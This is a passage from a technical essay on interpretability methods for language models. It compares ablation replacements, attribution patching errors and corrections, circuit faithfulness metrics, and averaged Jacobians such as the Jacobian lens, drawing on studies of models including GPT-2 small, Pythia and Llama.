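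In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component held the same information in both cases, so the extra loss does not measure its importance.

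Optimal ablation gives the lowest possible loss of any method whose replacement is independent of the input. The proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the activation is fixed at a, and let a* be the value that minimises g. A method that draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input, has an average loss of E[g(A)]. Since g(A) is at least g(a*) for every possible A,

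E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*).

This covers zero and mean ablation, where A is constant, and resample ablation. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input and may still carry useful information about it.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the minimum comes entirely from spoofing, because no constant carries information about the particular input. Optimal ablation therefore gives a good upper limit on the loss from deletion alone, but not an exact measure, since even the best constant may be somewhat misleading. They also acknowledge that the constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks, where spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

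### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the methods on the Mary-and-John task by ablating the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is the average activation over the sentences with other names.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
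|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical component's output with a better constant removes about two thirds of the loss measured under mean ablation and more than four fifths of the loss measured under resample ablation. The reduction is larger for the components with the greatest losses. The average loss falls from 0.0405 under mean ablation to 0.0035, which is 9% of its former size, while the median component retains 33% of its loss. Mean ablation therefore tends to overstate importance most for the components that it ranks highest.

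Mean ablation averages the replacements before the run, while resample ablation averages the outputs after it. The measured losses differ clearly between the two methods, but their rankings of components correlate almost equally well with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, at 0.825 and 0.828. The two methods may still rank some components differently. If these are Spearman correlations, the correlation between the mean and resample rankings could in principle be as low as 0.37. Counterfactual ablation is also only one possible reference, although Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompts exist.

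### When convexity explains the difference

Resample ablation raised the average loss by 38% compared with mean ablation. Jensen's inequality guarantees a difference in this direction if the loss is a convex function of the replaced activation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex in the ablated model's logits, so the guarantee holds whenever the logits are a linear function of the activation, which is most plausible near the end of the network. For earlier components, the later layers can be nonlinear enough to break convexity, and resample ablation may then have a lower loss for some of them.

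In the simplest case, we can also calculate how large the difference should be. Suppose the loss is the squared change in an output, and the output responds to the activation with a constant slope w. The average loss is then w²Var(a) under mean ablation. Under resample ablation it is w²E[(a′ − a)²], where a′ comes from an independent input. This equals 2w²Var(a), so the loss should be twice as large. Dividing one median share in the table by the other gives roughly 1.9, although a ratio of medians is only a rough estimate of the typical ratio.

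This simple model cannot be the full explanation, because it makes the mean the best possible constant, and in Li and Janson's experiment a different constant removed most of the loss. Li and Janson say mean ablation is justified under the model's conditions, which are a squared loss and an output that is linear in the activation with a slope unrelated to it. Convexity may explain why the mean does less damage than a random activation, but it does not make the mean a neutral value.

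If the score is the logit difference instead, the disagreement disappears because this score is linear in the logits. If mean and resample ablation use the same prompts, a gap between them on this score is a sign of nonlinear steps after the ablation.

### Circuit faithfulness

The choice matters more when researchers ablate most of a network at once. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test the Mary-and-John circuit this way, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They also compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms, and no two had used the same procedure.

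Ablating whole components gave lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Ablating only the connections between components gave much higher scores overall, with no statistically significant difference between the two methods. The procedure that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it ablates connections only at the token positions named in the circuit. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

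The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. A mean of n independent activations has 1/n of the variance of a single one, so resample ablation is like mean ablation with n = 1, and the results gradually approach those of full mean ablation as n grows. Wang and colleagues averaged about seven examples per sentence template. By the second-order formula, about a seventh of the difference between the two methods would remain with seven examples.

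How the researchers averaged the scores made a further difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then computed one percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher values by computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. With M for the full model's logit difference and r for the fraction recovered on a prompt, the original score is

E[rM] / E[M],

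which gives more weight to prompts where the full model strongly prefers the right name. The average of r treats all prompts equally, but it becomes unstable when M is close to zero. If M is 0.01 and the circuit's logit difference is 3, that prompt scores 30,000%. Some prompts in the data did score tens of thousands of per cent.

Even without these outliers, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences. The average can be high because prompts above 100% offset others far below it. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

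They found the largest effect in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the task of naming an athlete's sport. With three possible sports, guessing gives an accuracy of 33%. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about the same accuracy, as expected if the information is gone. Resample ablation gave 0%, a clear case of spoofing, because the replacement prompts always named an athlete from a different sport and so gave the model the wrong information.

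Sometimes two ablation methods disagree because they test different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the transformer works. One program calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resample ablation preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Three automated search methods seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used resample ablation for both the searches and the reference circuit.

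Li and Janson reported later in 2024 that optimal ablation allows small circuits to explain more of a model's behaviour. For the Mary-and-John task, they searched for the best circuit with 1,000 connections under each method. The loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and the best circuits found by automated search. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with a loss 84–85% lower than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower.

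This supports the view that earlier tests scored good circuits poorly because the replacement values were misleading. However, the researchers fitted the constants and the circuit together, so some of the improvement may come from constants that help the remaining components do the task in a new way. A low loss shows that a circuit can do the task with those constants, but not that the full model does it that way.

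### Later use on larger models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies mean ablation to larger models, four with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Each prompt was a true-or-false logic problem that stated some facts, gave a logical expression and ended with a question. The researchers ablated one of these parts at a time, layer by layer, and measured the fall in the probability of the right answer. The facts mattered mainly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held in all four models, and also when the expression came before the facts.

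Chen and colleagues chose the mean to remove information without inserting an unusual value, but they computed it over the tokens of the prompt instead of over a dataset. This mean still depends on the input, so it can retain some of the information they wanted to remove, and Li and Janson's proof does not apply to it. Their conclusions rely on the relative order of the three parts across layers, which should be less sensitive to the choice of replacement than the size of any one effect. They did not compare mean ablation with resample or optimal ablation, so their results do not show whether the ratios from GPT-2 small hold in larger models.

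### The case for mean ablation

Mean ablation takes little compute. The researcher computes one average for each component and position, then runs the model once per input. The method is also deterministic, so two researchers with the same dataset will get the same result. Resample ablation needs several runs per input, or many inputs, to average out the randomness of sampling. Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for each component, and the best constants change whenever the circuit does, so Li and Janson could not use it with two popular search methods that test or score connections one by one.

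On GPT-2 small, mean ablation did less damage than zero ablation, with an average loss of 0.0405 compared with 0.0584, and it agreed much better with the counterfactual ranking, at 0.825 compared with 0.590. Miller and colleagues give a more general reason to prefer mean ablation, which is that it removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. This lets a researcher study how the model chooses between Mary and John while leaving the shared part in place. Zero ablation is the better choice for also finding the components that make the model expect a name.

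When prompts differ in length, a mean computed separately at each position can identify a single prompt. Only the longest prompt reaches the final position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by averaging together all positions past the end of the shortest prompt.

With these precautions, mean ablation is a reasonable first pass for ranking components. It is much less suitable for measuring how much a model's performance depends on any one of them. To measure that, a researcher can repeat the ablation on the highest-ranked components using counterfactual prompts or an optimised constant, which is practical for a dozen components even when it is not for all of them.

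## Experiments that compare gradient estimates with real interventions

A large language model has billions of components, too many to test each one with a real intervention. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from gradients, and several groups have compared its estimates with real patches. These comparisons measure an error that arises on each input separately. This error comes from the same curvature as the gap between the average effect and the effect at the mean, but one can be large when the other is zero.

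### Attribution patching step by step

The method needs a pair of prompts, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a copy with other names. The researcher runs the model on both and saves all the activations. If a component's activation is a in the original run and a′ in the other run, a patch would change it by δ = a′ − a. A backward pass from the original run's score gives the gradient g for every activation. The dot product g·δ estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

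A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary run, so the procedure takes about as much as four runs, regardless of the number of components. Actually patching each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small would take 158 runs for the same pair. For individual neurons in a model like Chinchilla 70B, the procedure reduces computation by a factor of hundreds of millions.

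The method fails when the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unmodified model. This divergence is zero before a patch and cannot be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every component therefore gets an estimate of zero, whatever its real effect. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using scores such as the logit difference.

### Two errors from the same curvature

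On a single input, the effect of a patch is

F(a + δ) − F(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where H is the Hessian at a. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ, so its leading error is ½ δᵀHδ. Replacing a spread of activations by their mean leaves out ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is their covariance matrix. This term equals

½ E[ (a − ā)ᵀH(a − ā) ].

Both expressions multiply the same kind of curvature by a squared distance. The distance is from the old activation to the new one in attribution patching, and from each activation to the mean in averaging.

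If the replacement comes from an independent, randomly chosen input, the mean of δδᵀ is 2Σ. If H is also the same everywhere, the average linearisation error is tr(HΣ), exactly twice the difference between resample and mean ablation.

Most experiments do not meet these conditions. Matched prompts differ only in the names, so δ may miss many of the directions in which activations vary across a dataset. For an added vector, even a perfect measurement of the linearisation error can mislead about the gap. If F = a², adding d produces a linearisation error of d² on every input, but the gap is zero. In the earlier tent example, the gradient predicts the effect of adding 0.1 exactly on all three inputs, yet the effect at the mean has the opposite sign to the average effect. A large linearisation error shows that the score is nonlinear along the path of the patch, but it does not show the size or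 sign of the gap.

### An early comparison

Syed and colleagues compared estimates with real patches in a small transformer that completes docstrings, the descriptions inside Python functions. They patched the connections between components instead of whole components. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the real effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

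The slope alone does not show that the estimates overstate the real effects. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means that the real and estimated effects had almost the same spread, and the weak correlation is enough to make the line shallow. Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections. When they moved the activation gradually from its old value to its new one, the score followed a concave curve, so a straight line based on the slope at the starting point overshot.

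Despite these errors, the method outperformed ACDC, a search method that uses real patches, at recovering previously identified circuits on two of three tasks. A ranking can be good even when individual estimates are poor, because the connections in the circuit only have to score higher than the others.

### Zhang and Wang's measurements

Zhang and Wang made the broadest comparison, using models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they took the five attention heads with the largest real effects and expressed the average error of the gradient estimates as a percentage of the range of real effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task.

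The table shows five of these combinations, with two corrections that use the Hessian. In the "Greater-Than" task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the "facts" task, it has to complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
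| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction adds the missing term ½ δᵀHδ. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but only its product with δ is needed. Differentiating g·δ with respect to the activation gives Hδ, and multiplying that by δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. The five-step version divides the patch into five equal parts and computes a new gradient and Hessian product at the start of each. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

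On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on the Mary-and-John task. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch was too large for a second-order expansion, as in the logistic example with activations of ±4. Smaller steps fixed this, but little reduced the error on the facts task. Integrated gradients, which follows the gradient along the whole path of the patch, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, it still left an error of 64% for Pythia-410M on that task, within one point of the five-step correction. Since two such different methods left nearly the same error, something other than smooth curvature is probably responsible for much of it.

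The median relative error also depended on the patched component, at 4–7% for attention heads and 42–45% for the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues report that Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching for language models, had suspected the method would be less accurate for large components like the residual stream, because a larger change has a more nonlinear effect.

### Local and downstream curvature

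Zhang and Wang attribute the error mainly to the network downstream of the patch. The curvature of the final score was 2–66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function. For MLP neurons in three model families, the correlation between the two curvatures was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

This comparison does not rule out the activation function as a major cause. If a neuron turns its input z into the output u = f(z), the chain rule gives

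d²F/dz² = F′(u) f″(z) + F″(u) f′(z)².

Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with f″(z) alone. They left out the factor F′(u), the effect of the neuron's output on the score, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if the activation function caused most of the error.

Their measurements suggest that it often does. Patching a neuron's input has the same real effect as patching its output, because only the activation function lies between them. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate was 35% at the input and 4% at the output. Kramár and colleagues patched neuron outputs for this reason. Zhang and Wang patched attention heads after the attention step, so all the curvature is downstream of the patch.

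The gap for steering depends on how fast the curvature changes, which they estimated along the path of each patch. In GPT-2 small, the median rate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. The gap for an added vector may therefore be smaller near the output, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. But steering may push activations in different directions than the patches did, and the gap also depends on how widely activations spread.

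### Screen, flag and fix

To decide which estimates to trust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the missing term by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

A high score means the estimate may be unreliable. At a score of 1, the missing term is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. The procedure estimates every component's effect with attribution patching, then corrects the estimates only for components whose score exceeds a threshold.

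For example, one attention head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest real effect on the Mary-and-John task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th place.

The score flags most of the inaccurate estimates, but it also flags many that are more accurate. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all the components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

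Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation on one task. The saving is less clear than it looks, because the reliability score already contains the one-step correction, so applying that correction takes no further computation once the score is known. Flagging saves computation when the fix is a five-step correction or a real patch.

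For a single head, the real patch is better because it takes one run, while the five-step correction takes ten backward passes. A correction is worthwhile only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation, but a Hessian product for many components together also includes their effects on one another, which are absent when a researcher patches one component alone.

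### Agreement in one robot model but not another

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. For GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

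The disagreement was worst for reversed directions. In several layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while the real effect was strongly negative. Excluding these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but barely changed the ordinary correlation. The results combine many samples from robot demonstrations, so averaging over inputs evidently did not remove the linearisation error. The two models differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference makes the estimates fail.

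### Tests of suspected causes

Layer normalisation seemed a likely cause of errors in the gradient estimates, because its rescaling gives a gradient of zero to any patch that only lengthens or shortens the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on their GPT-2 models without normalisation. They had made these models by replacing the varying divisor with a fixed average in one place at a time, finetuning after each replacement. For GPT-2 small, the final loss was only 0.07 higher than that of a copy finetuned with normalisation.

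They then compared attribution patching with real patches of the residual stream on 480 Mary-and-John prompts. Without normalisation, the error per layer was 0.026 larger on average, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the error in GPT-2 small on this task. However, finetuning could have moved some nonlinear computation to other parts of the model, so the result may not hold for models that still have normalisation.

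There is better evidence that attention causes errors in gradient estimates. Where the softmax has saturated, the gradient is close to zero, even if a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. AtP\*, an improved method from Kramár and colleagues, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two ordinary runs. In Pythia-12B, AtP\* greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that attribution patching missed.

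Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* and tested it on Pythia-410M. It lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neuron inputs. The one-step Hessian correction lowered the error to 1.0% for attention heads and 11.7% for neuron inputs. Saturated attention therefore seems to explain part of the error for heads but very little of it for neurons.

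### Effects that cancel within one input

A small error in a gradient estimate can cause a large relative error in the total effect when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the real one. Kramár and colleagues found important neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had missed in this way. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

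GradDrop is meant to stop opposing effects from cancelling in the gradient estimate. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the opposing effect stops the cancellation, so the component no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompt pairs, because a near-perfect cancellation on one pair is usually weaker on another.

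Effects can also cancel between directions of the same activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts move the score in the opposite direction. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction of the final state moved the score three times as far as patching the entire state.

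Summing over token positions before taking absolute values causes a similar cancellation, as in Haklay and colleagues' ranking of the connections in GPT-2 small.

### Effects that cancel across inputs

Four prompts are enough to show how much the order matters when averaging over inputs.

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
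|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Component A ranks below B if the researcher averages the effects before taking absolute values, but far above B if the researcher takes absolute values first. A might be a head that always favours the name Mary, which helps when Mary is the right answer and hurts when John is. It contributes nothing to average performance, so a researcher looking for the mechanism that solves the task could reasonably leave it out, but one explaining the model's answer to prompt 2 would have to include it.

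Kramár and colleagues use one order for their estimates and the other for real effects, so A would rank first at the initial stage and then have a measured effect of zero. They accept such false positives because real patches can identify them with little computation, while a component that never ranks near the top may be missed. Syed and colleagues' basic method has no second stage of real patches, so A would stay in the circuit.

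Taking absolute values before averaging also gives noisy components higher scores. If the estimates for an irrelevant component are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, their mean absolute value is about 0.8s, however many prompts the researcher uses. The absolute value of their mean shrinks as the researcher adds prompts, to about 0.08s with 100 prompts.

### Products of averages

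Multiplying the average gradient by the average activation change omits their covariance when both vary across prompts. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* by Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) avoids this problem. To find neurons that make a model perform a task, the researchers multiply each neuron's average gradient by its average change in activation between prompts with and without worked examples. They then add that same average change on every prompt, so its covariance with the gradient is zero.

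The gradient estimates were still unreliable. Ernst and colleagues tested the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B by changing them one at a time. Some of them lowered the correct word's logit on average over 100 prompts. The estimates weren't missing a covariance, so the likely causes are the linear approximation and the modified gradient used to make the estimates more stable. Ernst and colleagues therefore use the first ranking only as a starting point and re-estimate the effects repeatedly as they adjust the intervention.

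For changes that do vary, Tanyel and Ayvaz give a condition under which one average change is enough. They take the gradient w halfway between the old and new activations, where the second-order errors on the two sides cancel, leaving only a third-order error. If every input's gradient points along the same line w̄, with a strength c that varies between inputs, then

E[w·δ] = w̄·E[cδ].

The average on the right gives more weight to changes on inputs where the gradient is strong. It is proportional to the ordinary mean change only if c and δ are uncorrelated. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that gradients at the final state share almost exactly the same direction when every prompt contrasts the same two answers. Gradients at earlier layers do not necessarily share a direction.

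### How much effects vary across inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable these averages are. For GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of patching each connection on each input. The coefficient of variation across inputs (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often about 0.5. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects linearly, it was often above 1, so the effects looked less consistent than they were.

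Circuit discovery then uses these scores to keep or drop each connection, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can add or remove one. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The index was higher for new datasets from the same generator (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), although the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

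The choice of average also affected which connections were found. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reference circuit had 28 connections. A method that summed scores over inputs found 16 connections, and its Jaccard index of 0.571 implies that all 16 were in the reference circuit. Using the median instead of the sum gave 10 connections and an index of 0.086, which implies that only three were in the reference circuit. Both methods' circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on 20% of inputs, so this measure of accuracy did not distinguish them.

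Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling, and tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling it stable. A circuit can score low because it is smaller than the reference, as the 16-connection circuit did at 0.571, or because most of its connections are different, as in the 10-connection circuit.

### Why a general claim needs an average

An average effect can be meaningful even when the effect varies between inputs. A claim that a connection helps GPT-2 small choose the right name is about a whole class of sentences. Méloux and colleagues accordingly define the target of circuit discovery as the expected effect over a distribution of inputs. An exact effect on one sentence describes only that sentence, and may depend partly on its particular names and objects.

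The average effect can also be estimated precisely when individual effects vary widely. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error of the mean is 5% of the mean if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. More inputs reduce this uncertainty, but they do not remove a linearisation error that has the same sign on most inputs.

How well the average describes individual inputs depends on the spread. If effects follow a bell-shaped distribution, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 means that about 2% of inputs have an effect with the opposite sign to the average, so the average nearly always gives the right direction for a single sentence. With a coefficient of 1, the share rises to 16%. Component A's effect is positive for half the prompts and negative for the other half, so its average of zero is wrong for every prompt. Reporting the standard deviation and the share of inputs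 with each sign would let readers tell these cases apart, and requires no extra runs once the individual effects have been measured.

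## Studies of averaged Jacobians

Attribution patching computes a new gradient for every input. Some other interpretability methods average the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, over many inputs and apply that average to each new input. The average Jacobian is easy to confuse with the Jacobian on one input, which is evaluated at that input's activation, or with the Jacobian at the mean, which is evaluated at the average activation.

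For the logistic function, each Jacobian is a single slope. Suppose half of the inputs have an activation of −4 and the other half have +2, so the mean is −1.

| Quantity | Slope |
|---|---|
| Jacobian on an input at −4 | 0.018 |
| Jacobian on an input at +2 | 0.105 |
| Average Jacobian | 0.061 |
| Jacobian at the mean, −1 | 0.197 |

The average Jacobian gives the correct average effect of a very small push, 0.061 per unit. That value is more than three times too large for the inputs at −4 and too small for those at +2. The Jacobian at the mean is too large for both groups, and so for their average. Averaging Jacobians therefore avoids mistaking the effect at the mean for the average effect, but a researcher can still mistake the average effect for the effect on a single input.

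### The Jacobian lens

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians to study how language models recall relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they showed that the mean Jacobian over a handful of examples closely approximates the step from a model's representation of the subject to the related attribute. The examples in each average shared a relation, so the network performed a similar task on all of them.

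The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, averages over text of every kind. It uses one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The mean covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps:

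readout = softmax( W_U norm( J_ℓ h ) ),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. On one prompt with the answer "red", the top word was "color" in the earlier of the readable layers, then "Mars", and finally "red". This general disposition is what the researchers wanted to isolate by averaging.

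Researchers compared the Jacobian lens with two older methods. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens first applies a linear map trained to predict the model's output. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars", the Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than either. On prompts that needed several steps of recall, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing another lens's direction.

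The researchers tested how much the results depended on the details of the method. Ten texts were enough to beat both older methods, and using a thousand brought only modest gains. They also tried medians instead of means, because the individual Jacobians sometimes had heavy tails. In other versions they held the attention patterns fixed, or counted only the current position or only later ones. They also varied the target layer. The formula above uses the last layer, but their standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped one layer earlier, and including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. The results were fairly consistent across these versions, which is good evidence that the average is stable, although it could still describe individual texts poorly.

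### What survives the averaging

An average Jacobian keeps an effect only to the extent that it points the same way in different places. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split this into three factors. For a push of length 1 in direction v, the length of the average response is

|J_ℓ v| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The magnitude a is the mean length of the response over texts and later positions. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the share of this length that remains after averaging over later positions within each text. It is 1 if the response stays the same from token to token, and low if it keeps changing direction. Context coherence, ρ_c, is the share of the remaining length that remains after also averaging over texts. Suppose a push moves the output by +3 in half of the texts and by −1 in the other half, equally at all later positions. The magnitude is 2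 and the average response is 1, so the context coherence is 0.5.

Ostrow and colleagues measured these factors in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They built lenses from 512 Wikipedia articles and tested the 50 leading directions on other kinds of text, including poems, recipes and contracts. All three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones. Part of this follows from the definition, since the leading directions are those with the largest product on the original articles. But the pattern is not specific to Wikipedia, since it also held on the other kinds of text.

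They also designed a task in which context reverses the meaning of a feature. A hidden state has two possible values, and the model sees it only some of the time. A key in the preceding token is either +1 or −1. If it is −1, the displayed value is the opposite of the true one. To predict the next token, an ideal predictor has to respond to the displayed value with one sign under one key and the opposite sign under the other. If the key is +1 with probability (1 + ψ)/2, the average sign is

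(1 + ψ)/2 − (1 − ψ)/2 = ψ,

so the context coherence is also ψ. When the two keys are equally common, ψ is zero and the feature disappears from the average Jacobian, although the predictor uses it in every text. This is the same cancellation that affects signed attribution scores.

In a small transformer trained on the task, the cancellation was weaker. The lens ranked three features, with ψ of 0, 0.75 and 1, in the predicted order, but the context coherence of the feature with ψ = 0 was much higher than zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a context-independent form. If so, averaging would lose less in real models than the ideal calculation implies.

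Large responses also count for more than small ones in an average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. They rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs and counted how many layer-position combinations had the right intermediate concept among the top ten words. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the largest 1%, it fell to 16.5. Many pairs in the ordinary average therefore seem to add mostly noise.

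Averaging can also change the structure of a matrix. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors along one of its main directions. If one Jacobian stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and another does the reverse, both have singular values of 3 and 1, but their average stretches each coordinate by 2. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if the same singular values are shuffled at random among a fixed set of directions, the average of many such matrices stretches every direction equally, however uneven the individual matrices are.

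To test whether real Jacobians behave this way, they computed 768 Jacobians in each of the four language models, from the middle layer to the last. The 96 texts came from 16 datasets, which included Wikipedia in several languages, computer code and news. When they plotted the 100 largest singular values in two dimensions, the average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones. The plot doesn't measure how much this difference would alter a readout.

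*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes 1,000 Jacobians for each of 32 layers. It calculates singular values for each sample but eigenvalues only for the mean matrix. The mean matrix's eigenvalues may not describe any sample. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have only zero eigenvalues, but their average has eigenvalues +1 and −1.

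### Average slopes and the best-fitting line

The average Jacobian can also be compared with the straight line that best fits the outputs. For a one-dimensional activation with probability density p and an output f(a), integration by parts gives

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da,

provided that f(a)p(a) goes to zero at both extremes. A Gaussian density with mean ā and variance s² satisfies p′(a) = −p(a)(a − ā)/s², so

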